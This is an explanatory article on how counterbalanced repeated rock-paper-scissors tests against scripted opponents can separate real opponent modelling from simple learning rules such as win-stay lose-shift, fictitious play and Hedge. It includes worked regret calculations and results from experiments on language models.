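# Simple Learning Rules and Opponent Models: What Counterbalanced Game Tests Show About an AI System's Ability to Model Minds

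## What does a counterbalanced test against scripted opponents rule out?

Opponent modelling means predicting what another player will do, either from that player's past moves or from what the player seems to know and want. Psychologists use the term mentalizing for the richer version, working out another person's beliefs and goals and acting on them, and count it as part of theory of mind. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do it too. Many of their tests are short stories followed by a question about what a character believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Play* that a right answer to a familiar kind of story may come from a learned response pattern, and that small changes to the story can change the answer.

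In a repeated game, the model plays round after round against one opponent and sees each result before choosing again. This seems like a better test, because the model's score should rise if it has worked the opponent out. But scores also rise for other reasons, so much of the skill in designing these experiments is in choosing opponents so that the effects of the less interesting causes cancel out.

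The usual game is rock-paper-scissors. Both players move at once. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. In the simplest scoring a win earns +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, which gives the player these payoffs:

| Player's move | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
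| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The best reply to an opponent is the move that earns the most against whatever that opponent is doing. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is paper. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock–paper–scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move at random a third of the time, regardless of what happened before. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes this as the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation. But a player who uses it earns 0 on average against everybody, even an opponent who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper.

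A scripted opponent is a program that plays by a rule the experimenter knows. The simplest always plays rock. Dyson and Asad (2021), in *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments*, used one that played a favourite move in 66.67% of rounds. Other scripts follow sequences. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, analysed 300-round games between people and seven bots that each followed a rule 90% of the time. One bot played whatever would beat its own last move, and another copied the person's last move. People won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds against the four simplest bots, where chance would give 33%. They won 34.1% against the most complicated bot, no better than guessing. Its next move depended on both the last result and its own last change of move. Because the experimenter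 wrote the rule, they can compute the best possible score and measure how far short of it a player falls.

### What can be balanced

A player who beats an opponent that favours scissors may have noticed the bias, or may just like rock. In *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* (Dyson, 2021), 36 people played an opponent that spread its moves evenly in random order, and they chose rock 35.18% of the time and scissors 30.61%. Other studies have not found this preference for rock consistently, but an experimenter can't know in advance which move a given player prefers. Counterbalancing deals with this by varying the opponent's favoured move, so that some games lean to rock, some to paper and some to scissors. The effects of a player's fixed preference then cancel out across games. Dyson and Asad balanced the favoured move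 across their players in this way, and people still won 43.78% of rounds, more than the one third expected from a fixed preference. So people do adapt to an opponent's bias, though a player who replied correctly from the start would have won about two thirds.

The order of opponents needs the same treatment, since players get better with practice, get bored, and carry habits from one opponent to the next. Dyson and Asad found such carry-over when they measured how often people kept the same move across three consecutive rounds against a random opponent. People did so 40.26% of the time when the session also contained an opponent with a favourite move, and 31.14% when it contained a program that looked for the person's biases. The random opponent was equally random in both sessions. Dyson and Asad arranged their conditions in a Latin square, a schedule in which each condition takes each position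 equally often. This spreads the carry-over evenly across opponents without removing it, so it can't be mistaken for skill against one of them.

In rock-paper-scissors both players have the same role, but in matching pennies and hide-and-seek one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. A player that tends to copy its opponent's last move blindly will do well as the seeker against a repetitive opponent and badly as the hider, so testing it in both roles exposes the habit. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on records of such games and set it against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The fine-tuned model earned +1.9 points per 50-round match as seeker and −14.7 as hider, so it would have looked modestly successful if it had been tested only as seeker.

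Labels and positions also affect which moves people choose, and they affect language models strongly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models put inflated probability on an action named A, and that this bias followed the letter when the experimenters switched the order of the options. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) controls for such effects by drawing one of six letter pairs for each trial and shuffling the order of the options in every round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) kept its options as A and B, in that order, in its main experiment, and lists this as an unresolved robustness question.

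Balancing labels stops a bias from looking like skill, but it can also make a completely rigid player look like a random one. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six language models a version of matching pennies in twelve wordings: three pairs of letters, each assigned to the two actions both ways round and listed in both orders. In the game where the payoffs gave the player no reason to prefer either action, Google's Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Each action came first half the time, so the pooled results showed a 50–50 split, the same as equilibrium play would produce. Foster concludes that such shares "come from counterbalancing rather than mixing". Distinguishing a rigid player from a random one therefore requires looking at the results for each wording separately.

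### Why a fixed strategy averages zero

With the favoured move balanced, one can prove that no fixed way of playing gets anywhere. Let the player face always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors for equally many rounds, and let it choose rock with probability $r$, paper with probability $p$ and scissors with probability $s$, whatever happens. Its average payoff per round is

- $p - s$ against always-rock,
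- $s - r$ against always-paper,
- $r - p$ against always-scissors.

These add up to zero for every choice of $r$, $p$ and $s$, because each row of the payoff table totals 0 and a mixture of moves is a weighted average of rows. A player who goes 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors earns +0.2, −0.5 and +0.3. Always playing rock earns 0, −1 and +1, and equilibrium play earns 0 against each opponent. All three strategies average 0, so the average can't distinguish between them.

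The result also holds for a player who follows a timetable, such as rock for ten rounds and then paper for ten, because the sum is zero in each round separately. It also holds when each opponent favors a move without always playing it, provided that in each round the three opponents' mixtures average to a third of each move. The zero depends on the scoring. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier human experiment and scores a win as 3, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Each move's scores against the three constant opponents then total 2, so every fixed mixture averages two thirds of a point per round. Under this scoring, a researcher who took any positive score as a sign of learning would wrongly conclude that a player choosing at random had learned.

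Scripts that react to the player are harder to counterbalance. If an opponent always plays the move that loses to the player's last one, a player who always chooses rock faces scissors in every round after the first and scores +1 each time without adapting. The experimenter can correct for this by adding a script that copies the player's last move and another that beats it. Whatever the player's last move was, the three scripts then play rock, paper and scissors once each, so a fixed strategy again averages zero. The bots that Cross and colleagues studied include the script that copies the last move and the one that beats it, but not the one that loses to it, so a player who repeats one move mostly ties with the first and loses to the second.

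A player choosing evenly at random for 300 rounds will average between about −0.09 and 0.09 points per round 95% of the time, so a score of 0.05 could easily be luck. A score well above that range shows that the player's moves depended on which opponent it was facing. Either the player used the results of earlier rounds or something identified the opponent beforehand. In ordinary play, Xie and colleagues rule out the second explanation by withholding the opponent's identity, which leaves adaptation. I would not make a narrower claim, because the proof doesn't cover how the player adapted.

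### How much a set of opponents demands

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a measure of how much a player needs to adapt to a given set of opponents. It is based on regret, which is the payoff of the best possible play against an opponent minus the payoff the player got. Two opponents are drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and the player uses the best reply to the first against the second. The average regret per round over all such draws is the cross-opponent regret.

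Against the three constant opponents, the best reply to any one of them has an average regret of 1.0 per round across the set. Paper, the best reply to always-rock, earns the maximum of +1 against it, for a regret of 0. Paper ties with always-paper, for a regret of 1, and loses to always-scissors, for a regret of 2. By symmetry, the best replies to always-paper and always-scissors have the same average. If a single reply were best against every opponent in the set, the average regret would be 0, and a high score against that set would be no evidence of adaptation.

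A fixed strategy also has a regret of exactly 1.0 here, because it averages 0 when +1 was possible. In experiments by Riemer and colleagues, several open-source language models came close to that regret by playing the three moves about equally often against an opponent that never changed its move.

High cross-opponent regret does not guarantee a balanced test. Without always-scissors in the set, the four possible draws give regrets of 0, 1, 2 and 0, an average of 0.75, so the test still looks demanding. But a player who always plays paper earns +1 against always-rock and 0 against always-paper, averaging +0.5 without adapting. An experimenter therefore needs to check separately that every fixed strategy averages zero across the opponents.

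### Scores, policy models and agent models

Suppose a player faces an opponent that favours rock, and by round 20 the player has settled on paper. At least three different things could explain this adaptation.

The player might keep a score for each of its own moves. If paper has scored well lately and scissors badly, it plays paper. It doesn't predict what the opponent will do, and it would behave the same way if the three moves were levers on a slot machine.

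It might instead have a policy model, which predicts the opponent's next move from past play. Such a player estimates the chance of rock at about two in three and can choose paper because paper beats rock. It does this without attributing beliefs or goals to the opponent.

Or the player might have an agent model, which predicts the opponent's move from the beliefs, goals or knowledge the player attributes to it. For example, the player might reason, "It thinks I will play scissors again, and it wants to win, so it will play rock." The player would again respond with paper.

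Researchers don't always distinguish exploiting a pattern in an opponent's play from modeling the opponent. Cross and colleagues are right that only non-random patterns can lift a player above chance, but they go too far in concluding that a player's results directly reflect its ability to build a predictive model of the opponent. A player can also exploit a pattern by noticing which of its own moves score well. Xie and colleagues hold that payoff alone does not establish belief inference, because a model may be exploiting move frequencies or regularities in the rewards. Their scripted opponents let them measure the difference, because the simulator supplies the probability that the opponent will take a given action and, for opponents that hold beliefs, the probability that the opponent assigns to the player's next action. Forecasting the opponent's action takes only a policy model, while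 tracking what the opponent expects the player to do comes much closer to an agent model.

Riemer and colleagues doubt that the distinction matters for defining the ability. They define a capability by the problem it solves, and in their view a player can adapt perfectly well to others without any explicit model of them. This is a reasonable way to define a skill, but claims about mentalizing are about how the player works internally, and the definition leaves open what a researcher can infer about that from the skill.

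In behavioural economics, level-k reasoning ranks players by how many steps of "you think that I think" they carry out. Suppose Ann has just played rock. A level-0 player doesn't consider the other player's thinking and, by a common convention, repeats their last move. At level 1, Ben assumes Ann is a level-0 player, expects rock again and plays paper. At level 2, Ann expects Ben to reason this way and plays scissors. At level 3, Ben expects scissors and plays rock. Because there are only three moves, they repeat at higher levels. Ben plays paper again at level 7, so we can't tell from a single move how many steps a player took.

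The levels don't correspond exactly to the three possibilities. Wang and colleagues class a player that only tracks the opponent's move frequencies as level 1, because it doesn't consider that the opponent might be modelling it in return. Such a player needs only a policy model. A level-2 move need not involve modelling a mind either. Ann's reasoning refers to what Ben expects, but she would make the same move if she had only noticed that paper tends to follow her rock, or that scissors tends to win after she has played rock. Which of the three does a player have when it passes a counterbalanced test: scores for its own moves, a policy model or an agent model?

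## How do simple learning rules pass such a test?

A player only needs to settle on a different move against each of always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors to pass the test. Some learning rules from the 1950s do this within a round or two, without attributing beliefs or goals to the opponent. They are generic online learners, which improve their play from feedback and would work the same way against a slot machine.

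### Win-stay lose-shift

The simplest rule is to repeat the last move if it won and change it after a loss or a tie. In rock-paper-scissors, changing leaves two options, and we assume the player picks between them with equal probability. The player has to remember only its last move and whether that move won.

Suppose the opponent always plays rock. The player's first move is random, so a third of the time it starts with paper and keeps playing it. Otherwise it switches after each round it doesn't win, and each switch has a one-in-two chance of landing on paper, so it takes two rounds on average to find it. Since this happens in two thirds of games, the player averages about 1.3 non-winning rounds per game and scores an average of 98 points over 100 rounds. By symmetry, it does equally well against always-paper and always-scissors, whereas every fixed strategy averages zero across the three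 opponents.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed the rule for a gambler who has two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. The gambler keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. If the coins land heads with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the share of heads settles at

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta}{2-(\alpha+\beta)}$$

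With a 90% coin and a 10% coin this comes to 82%, against 90% for a gambler who knew which coin was better. Robbins calculated that in the long run a gambler using this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with one who knows the better coin, while a gambler who picks a coin at random and keeps it can lose 50 cents. He also described a rule whose average loss per toss shrinks to zero. The gambler tries each coin at scheduled times that become rarer, and otherwise uses the coin with the better average so far. Both rules count as learning, even though the "opponent" is a pair of coins.

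The rule can look more social when the opponent is another player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund simulated the evolution of many strategies for this game. They reported that the rule did better than the previous favourite, tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last choice.

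Suppose two win-stay lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The defector does well and defects again, while the other does badly and switches to defecting. Now both do badly, so both switch back to cooperating. Each player reacted only to its own last payoff, though an observer might call the sequence retaliation followed by forgiveness.

Win-stay lose-shift does worse when the opponent is noisy. Let the opponent play rock 90% of the time and split the rest evenly. The player now abandons paper after 10% of the rounds in which it plays it. From either of the other moves it fails to win 95% of the time and then picks paper half the time, so it returns with probability 0.475. In the long run departures and returns balance. If $x$ is the share of rounds in which it plays paper,

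$$0.1\,x = 0.475\,(1-x)$$

which gives $x \approx 0.83$. It wins 90% of those rounds and 5% of the others, about 75% overall. The best reply, paper every time, wins 90%. The rule's weakness is that it discards a good move after one bad result, however many times the move has won before.

If the opponent plays its favourite move two thirds of the time and splits the rest evenly, the same calculation gives a win rate of 44.4%, within a percentage point of what people managed in Dyson and Asad's experiment. Their score therefore gives no reason to credit them with anything more sophisticated than win-stay lose-shift. It doesn't show that they used that rule, though, because many mixtures of good and bad play produce the same average.

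### Fictitious play

A player with a longer memory can avoid overreacting to one bad result. Fictitious play works like this:

1. Count how often the opponent has made each move.
2. Treat those frequencies as the probabilities of its next move.
3. Play the best reply, choosing at random if several moves are equally good.

Suppose that after ten rounds the opponent has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once. Playing rock every round would have scored −2, paper +5 and scissors −3, so the player chooses paper.

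George W. Brown defined the procedure in 1951. He conjectured that if both players use it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, their average payoffs approach the value of the game, which each can guarantee by playing the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved the conjecture, according to MIT's *6.853 Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero. Two players can approach equilibrium payoffs by counting each other's past moves, without working out what the other is thinking.

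Against always-rock, fictitious play can fail to win only in the first round, before it has any counts. It starts with a non-winning move two thirds of the time, so it averages about 0.7 non-winning rounds and 99 points out of 100. Against the opponent that plays rock 90% of the time, it soon settles on paper, because a few exceptions hardly change the counts, and it wins close to 90% of rounds.

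This player has a policy model, but it treats the opponent's policy as a fixed mixture of moves, so it adapts slowly when the policy changes. Suppose an opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and then switches permanently to paper. Against the record of those 100 rounds, paper scores +100 and scissors −100. Each new round adds a point to scissors and nothing to paper, so the player keeps choosing paper, and tying, for another 200 rounds. Win-stay lose-shift would need about two rounds to find scissors. An experimenter who changed opponents without telling the player could easily mistake these 200 rounds for an inability to learn.

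### Hedge and its guarantee

Neither rule so far has a guaranteed limit on how badly it can do. In 1957 James Hannan showed that a learner can be guaranteed an average payoff that approaches that of the best fixed move in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. A learner with this guarantee is called a no-regret learner. This benchmark is weaker than the one Riemer and colleagues use, which compares a player with the best possible play against that opponent, including play that changes from round to round.

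Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is the standard example. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, built a method of this kind for repeated games out of earlier work on combining the predictions of several experts, and developed it further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The learner keeps a running total for each of its moves, counting what the move earned or would have earned in every round so far. If $G_i$ is the total for move $i$, it plays that move with probability

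$$p_i=\frac{e^{\eta G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta G_j}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the totals affect the choice. At $\eta = 0$ the player ignores them and plays at random, and at a very high rate it nearly always plays the move with the best total.

With $\eta = 0.148$, a value explained below, and an opponent who always plays rock, each move has probability one third in the first round. After that round, paper has a total of +1, rock 0 and scissors −1, so their probabilities become 38%, 33% and 29% respectively. The probability of paper reaches 78% after ten rounds and 95% after twenty.

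In this form, Hedge is a payoff-only learner because it keeps scores for its own moves and predicts nothing, although it makes the same choices as a smoothed version of fictitious play. It requires the payoffs the other moves would have earned, which a rock-paper-scissors player can work out from the opponent's move and the payoff table. In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues removed this requirement with a version for slot machines, where the gambler sees only the payout of the arm they pulled. They also applied this version to repeated games in which the player doesn't know the payoff table.

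The guarantee is easiest to state when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Let there be $M$ moves and $T$ rounds. The regret is the total payoff of the best fixed move minus the learner's expected total. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, give a standard bound, which for a constant learning rate becomes

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln M}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

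The first term is large if the learner adjusts too slowly, and the second is large if it overreacts. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln M/T}$, where it is $\sqrt{T\ln M/2}$.

For 100 rounds and three moves, the best learning rate is 0.296. Each term is then about 3.71, so the bound is 7.41. Payoffs from −1 to +1 cover twice the range, which doubles the bound to 14.8 and halves the rate to the 0.148 used above. With this tuning, Hedge falls at most about 15 points behind the best fixed move over 100 rounds, on average over its own random choices. The proof requires no assumption about the opponent, so the bound holds against a constant script, a person, or a program with access to Hedge's code and its probabilities before every round.

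Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that this bound is nearly tight. With three moves and a long match, an adversary that can set each move's payoff freely can force a regret of at least 94% of the bound. A rock-paper-scissors opponent has less freedom because each of its moves fixes all three payoffs at once, so the worst-case regret in this game may be lower.

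The guarantee is enough to pass the balanced test. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best fixed move earns 100 points, so Hedge must earn at least 85 on average, and its exact probabilities give about 92. Against an opponent that plays its favourite move two thirds of the time, the best fixed move earns about 50 points and Hedge at least 35. A player choosing at random for 100 rounds scores within about 16 points of zero 95% of the time, so scores like these would be clearly above chance.

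Hedge can pass a counterbalanced test even though every fixed move averages zero across the opponents. It is guaranteed only to score nearly as well as the best fixed move, but that guarantee applies to each match separately, and the best move changes with the opponent. Hedge therefore scores nearly as well as paper against always-rock, scissors against always-paper, and rock against always-scissors.

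Hedge is nevertheless the slowest of the three learners against a constant opponent, because its protection against devious opponents slows it even against a simple one. Mourtada and Gaïffas studied how much of this delay is avoidable. They compared the constant rate with one that starts high and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the round number. When one move is better than the others by a steady margin, total regret stops growing under the falling rate, while under the constant rate it keeps growing with the planned length of the match.

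Against an opponent that always plays rock, constant-rate Hedge, retuned for a match of 10,000 rounds, scores about 75 points less than always playing paper would. The falling-rate version scores about 3 points less, however long the match is, although its worst-case guarantee for 100 rounds is weaker, at 21 points instead of 15. Two no-regret learners can produce quite different learning curves against the same script, so a slow curve doesn't by itself indicate that a player is struggling to understand its opponent.

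### Where the rules break

All three rules do well when one move is better than the others for most of the match. If the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, every fixed move wins once, ties once and loses once per cycle. Even the best fixed move then has a net score of zero, but a player who sees the pattern can win every round.

Win-stay lose-shift gains from this cycle by accident. Suppose it has just beaten rock with paper. It keeps paper while the opponent moves to paper, and they tie. It then switches to rock or scissors while the opponent moves to scissors, so it either wins or ties again. After its first win or tie, it never loses. Every win leads to a tie and half the ties lead to a win, so it wins one round in three and averages +1/3 per round.

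If the opponent cycles the other way, from rock to scissors to paper, the player happens to do badly. After beating rock with paper, it keeps paper and loses to scissors. It then switches to rock, which loses to the opponent's paper, or to scissors, which wins. Overall, it loses twice as often as it wins and averages −1/3. An experimenter who used only the first cycle would see a player that appeared to exploit the sequence. Using both directions equally often brings the player's average to zero.

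Fictitious play loses to both cycles. At the start of each lap the counts are equal, so it chooses at random and averages 0 for that round. In the first cycle, the opponent has then played one extra rock, so the player chooses paper and ties with paper. After one extra rock and one extra paper, paper is still the best reply, but it loses to scissors, so the player loses one point per lap, an average of −1/3 per round. In the reverse cycle, it plays paper against scissors and then rock against paper, losing two points per lap, an average of −2/3 per round. It does worse than a player who ignores the opponent, because the extra counts are always for moves the opponent has just made and will not make next.

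Hedge tuned for 100 rounds makes the same kind of mistake but loses much less, about 0.05 points per round against either cycle, or 5 points in 100 rounds. This is consistent with its low-regret guarantee, which means only that no single move played every round would have done much better. Hedge still fails completely to exploit the opponent, from whom it could have won nearly 100 points.

A player can beat both cycles with one small addition, a table recording what the opponent played after each of its own moves. Each round, the player looks up the opponent's last move, finds the move that usually came next, and plays the best reply. Against either cycle, the player guesses for the first four rounds because it has no record yet for the move it looks up. By the fifth round it has seen what follows each move, and it wins every round from then on. It averages 96 points over 100 rounds.

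The long-run averages in points per round are below, with Hedge at the rate 0.148.

| Opponent | Win-stay lose-shift | Fictitious play | Hedge | Transition table | Best fixed move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Rock 90% of the time | +0.63 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, repeated | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.05 | +1.00 | 0 |
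| Rock, scissors, paper, repeated | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.05 | +1.00 | 0 |

The table-keeper has a better policy model than fictitious play, but its nine counts don't represent what the opponent wants, knows or expects, and the same table would also predict the next colour of a traffic light.

A design excludes only the rules it was balanced against. Constant opponents in balanced proportions exclude fixed strategies. Adding cycles in both directions also excludes fictitious play and Hedge and removes the lucky gain of win-stay lose-shift, but a transition table keyed to the last move still passes. The experimenter can keep that table to half a point per round by repeating the sequence rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, in which rock is followed by rock half the time and by paper half the time. However, a table keyed to the last two moves wins every round once it has filled up.

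Scripts that react to the player lead to the same escalation. In one balanced trio, one script copies the player's last move, one beats it and one loses to it. Win-stay lose-shift averages zero against each of them. Against the third, it wins every round if it happens to win the first and otherwise never wins, and the two possibilities cancel out on average. A table of what the opponent does after each of the player's own moves beats all three scripts. Using that table means responding to the player's influence on the opponent, but this need not involve social reasoning, since a vending machine also responds to what its user did last.

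A learner with a longer memory needs more rounds. A table keyed to both players' last moves has nine rows, and one keyed to their last two moves has 81. Each row needs at least one visit to be useful, so a learner that would succeed in a long match can fail in a short one. But making the rule harder in this way doesn't favour players who attribute a mind to the opponent. In the games that Cross and colleagues analysed, the most complicated bot's rule covers only nine combinations of last result and last change of move. A learner with a nine-row table would learn that rule well within 300 rounds, even though the bot breaks it 10% of the time. People attribute beliefs and goals to others in daily life, yet they did no better than guessing against this bot.

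### Early tests on language models

Language models can behave like these learners too. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured regret directly in GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker models of that period. In each round of the basic experiment, the model chose between two actions by giving a probability for each. The prompt listed the losses for both actions in every earlier round. It included an instruction to use this history but didn't explain how, and it didn't mention regret.

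Park and colleagues tested whether the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret learner. No finite experiment can settle that, so they checked whether regret per round tended to fall and also fitted a growth exponent, where a value below 1 suggests that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The models passed in most cases, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. Over 500 rounds of randomly generated losses, with the history condensed into totals, GPT-4o's exponents were 0.85 and 0.86, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for the algorithm family that includes Hedge. At an exponent of 0.85, doubling the number of rounds multiplies regret by about 1.8, so GPT-4o's regret per round fell slowly.

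Park and colleagues then had models play repeated games with one another, and regret again grew slowly in most of them. Each model saw only a history of its own payoffs, never the payoff table, so this was close to a pure test of payoff-only learning. A model could do well without knowing that other players existed. When asked to explain their choices, models tended to describe using the sum or average of past payoffs and adding some randomness, much as Hedge does. These explanations are weak evidence of what a model computes, but they fit the scores.

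The failures are more informative. GPT-4 easily spotted a sequence in which the better action alternated, which defeats a learner that always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. When Park and colleagues added noise to the losses, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo showed reliable evidence of slow regret growth. But the noise changed only the size of the losses, and from the third round on the better action still alternated perfectly. A table recording which action did better in the round after each one did would have caught the pattern.

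The models also failed against an adaptive sequence. After GPT-4 stated its probabilities, the experimenters assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. A model that puts 80% on one action has an expected loss of 8 per round, while always choosing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5 per round on average, because the two losses add up to 10 each round. Hedge limits its losses by keeping its probabilities close to even when neither action has a clear lead.

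These results come from models that newer ones have long since replaced, and Park and colleagues declined to say whether language models in general are no-regret learners. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested GPT-4o and five later models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. When the models played one another, the next move depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 runs, as it did for 36 of 90 people in the experiment they used for comparison. One would expect this dependence from win-stay lose-shift and similar rules.

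Zheng and colleagues also set the models against two bots. The first repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. On average, the models finished 4.50 wins ahead of this bot and people finished 2.01 ahead. The second bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move it had just beaten. On average, people finished 6.42 wins ahead of this bot and the models finished 6.44 behind. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, finishing 20.33 wins behind, and only Claude 3.7 finished ahead, by less than one win.

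Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle in settings that require theory-of-mind inference. Beating the second bot doesn't require it. Once a win-stay lose-shift player wins a round, it repeats its winning move, the bot repeats its losing one, and the player wins every remaining round as long as the bot follows its rule. People may beat this bot more because they tend to repeat winning moves than because they understand it. The models' losses show that they failed to exploit a very simple pattern, which is a more basic failure than being unable to model a mind.

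## When does a learner count as having a model of its opponent?

Fictitious play predicts the opponent's next move, while Hedge only keeps scores for its own moves. By the definitions used so far, fictitious play has a policy model and Hedge has no model of the opponent. But their formulas are the same apart from some smoothing, so a researcher who sees only the moves can describe the player as having an opponent model or as having none.

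### Scores and beliefs that lead to the same play

Let $u(i,j)$ be what move $i$ earns when the opponent plays $j$, and suppose that after $t$ rounds the opponent has played move $j$ a total of $n_j$ times. In Hedge's total for move $i$, all the rounds with the same opposing move contribute the same amount, so we can group them:

$$G_i=\sum_j n_j\,u(i,j)=t\sum_j \frac{n_j}{t}\,u(i,j)=t\,E_i$$

The fractions $n_j/t$ are the observed frequencies of the opponent's moves, so $E_i$ is the expected payoff of move $i$ under fictitious play. Hedge's total for move $i$ is $E_i$ times the number of rounds.

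Ordinary fictitious play always picks the move with the highest $E_i$, however small its lead. Smoothed, or logit, fictitious play picks move $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda E_i}$, where the precision $\lambda$ controls how strongly the player favors the best reply. Hedge picks move $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta G_i}$, which equals $e^{(\eta t)E_i}$, so Hedge with rate $\eta$ is smoothed fictitious play with precision $\eta t$.

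Take the opponent who has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once, and a Hedge player with $\eta = 0.3$:

| Move | Total so far | Expected payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −2 | −0.2 | 10.1% |
| Paper | +5 | +0.5 | 82.4% |
| Scissors | −3 | −0.3 | 7.5% |

The score-keeper multiplies its totals by 0.3, and a player with beliefs and a precision of 3 multiplies its expected payoffs by 3. Both get 1.5 for paper, −0.6 for rock and −0.9 for scissors, so they choose with the same probabilities.

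Two fields arrived at this rule separately. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) traces it to Fudenberg and Levine in game theory and to Freund and Schapire in computer science. Game theorists usually describe a player who responds to how often the opponent has played each action. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (2016) describes a player who keeps a "performance score" for each of its own actions, and states the rule without mentioning a forecast.

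Looking inside the learner wouldn't settle which description is right. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who knows the round number can work out the opponent's counts from Hedge's totals. The number of rocks, for example, is

$$n_{\text{rock}}=\frac{t+G_{\text{paper}}-G_{\text{scissors}}}{3}=\frac{10+5+3}{3}=6$$

A researcher who found three running totals in a program's memory could truthfully report that the memory encodes how often the opponent plays each move. The transition table that beat both cycles also has a score-keeping counterpart, which keeps a separate set of Hedge totals for each of the opponent's moves instead of counting what follows each one. So the problem remains even with a more detailed policy model.

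The equivalence also helps explain why fictitious play lost far more to the two cycles than Hedge did. Fictitious play commits fully to an action that leads by one point, while Hedge at a low learning rate barely reacts to such a lead. Having beliefs can't account for the difference, since Hedge's play can also be described in terms of beliefs. Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, note that fictitious play lacks the no-regret guarantee and that smoothing nearly provides it.

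How the precision changes over time matters too. Against always-rock, a player with a fixed precision of 3 settles at playing paper 95% of the time, and for the rest of the match it earns about 0.05 points per round less than it would by always playing paper. This fits the result in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) that fixed smoothing keeps long-run regret small but doesn't eliminate it. Under Hedge, the precision grows with $t$, so the probability of playing paper approaches 100%.

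The two descriptions hold only if the player knows what every move would have earned and its own payoffs stay the same. If the payoffs changed mid-match, a player with counts could recompute its expectations, but Hedge's totals would still contain the old payoffs.

### Reinforcement and belief in one formula

Many learners ignore what the moves they didn't play would have earned. In simple reinforcement learning, the player adds each payoff to the score of the move that earned it and leaves the other scores unchanged. *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) combines this kind of learning with belief learning in one formula.

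Each move has an attraction $A_i$, which determines how likely the player is to choose it. Let $u_i$ be what move $i$ earned or would have earned in the latest round, and let $N$ be a running measure of experience. After each round the attraction becomes

$$A_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{\varphi N A_i+w_i u_i}{\rho N+1}$$

and $N$ becomes $\rho N+1$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the move the player made and $\delta$ for the others. The parameter $\varphi$ controls how much of the old attraction survives, and $\rho$ controls how much of the past experience does.

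Suppose both players have just chosen rock. Rock earned 0, paper would have earned +1 and scissors −1. With $\delta = 0$ the player learns nothing about paper from this round. With $\delta = 1$ paper gets the full point of credit, and with $\delta = 0.5$ it gets half a point.

All three of our learners fit into the formula, if each starts with no attractions and no experience:

| Learner | δ | φ | ρ | Choice of move |
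|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | Highest attraction |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 | Highest attraction |
| Hedge | 1 | 1 | 0 | Logit with rate η |

The fit for win-stay lose-shift is exact after wins and losses. After a tie, all three attractions are zero, so the player picks among all its moves, whereas the rule described earlier makes it switch. For fictitious play, $\rho = 1$ makes the attractions average payoffs. Setting $\rho$ to 0 would make them total payoffs, but the same move would still have the highest attraction.

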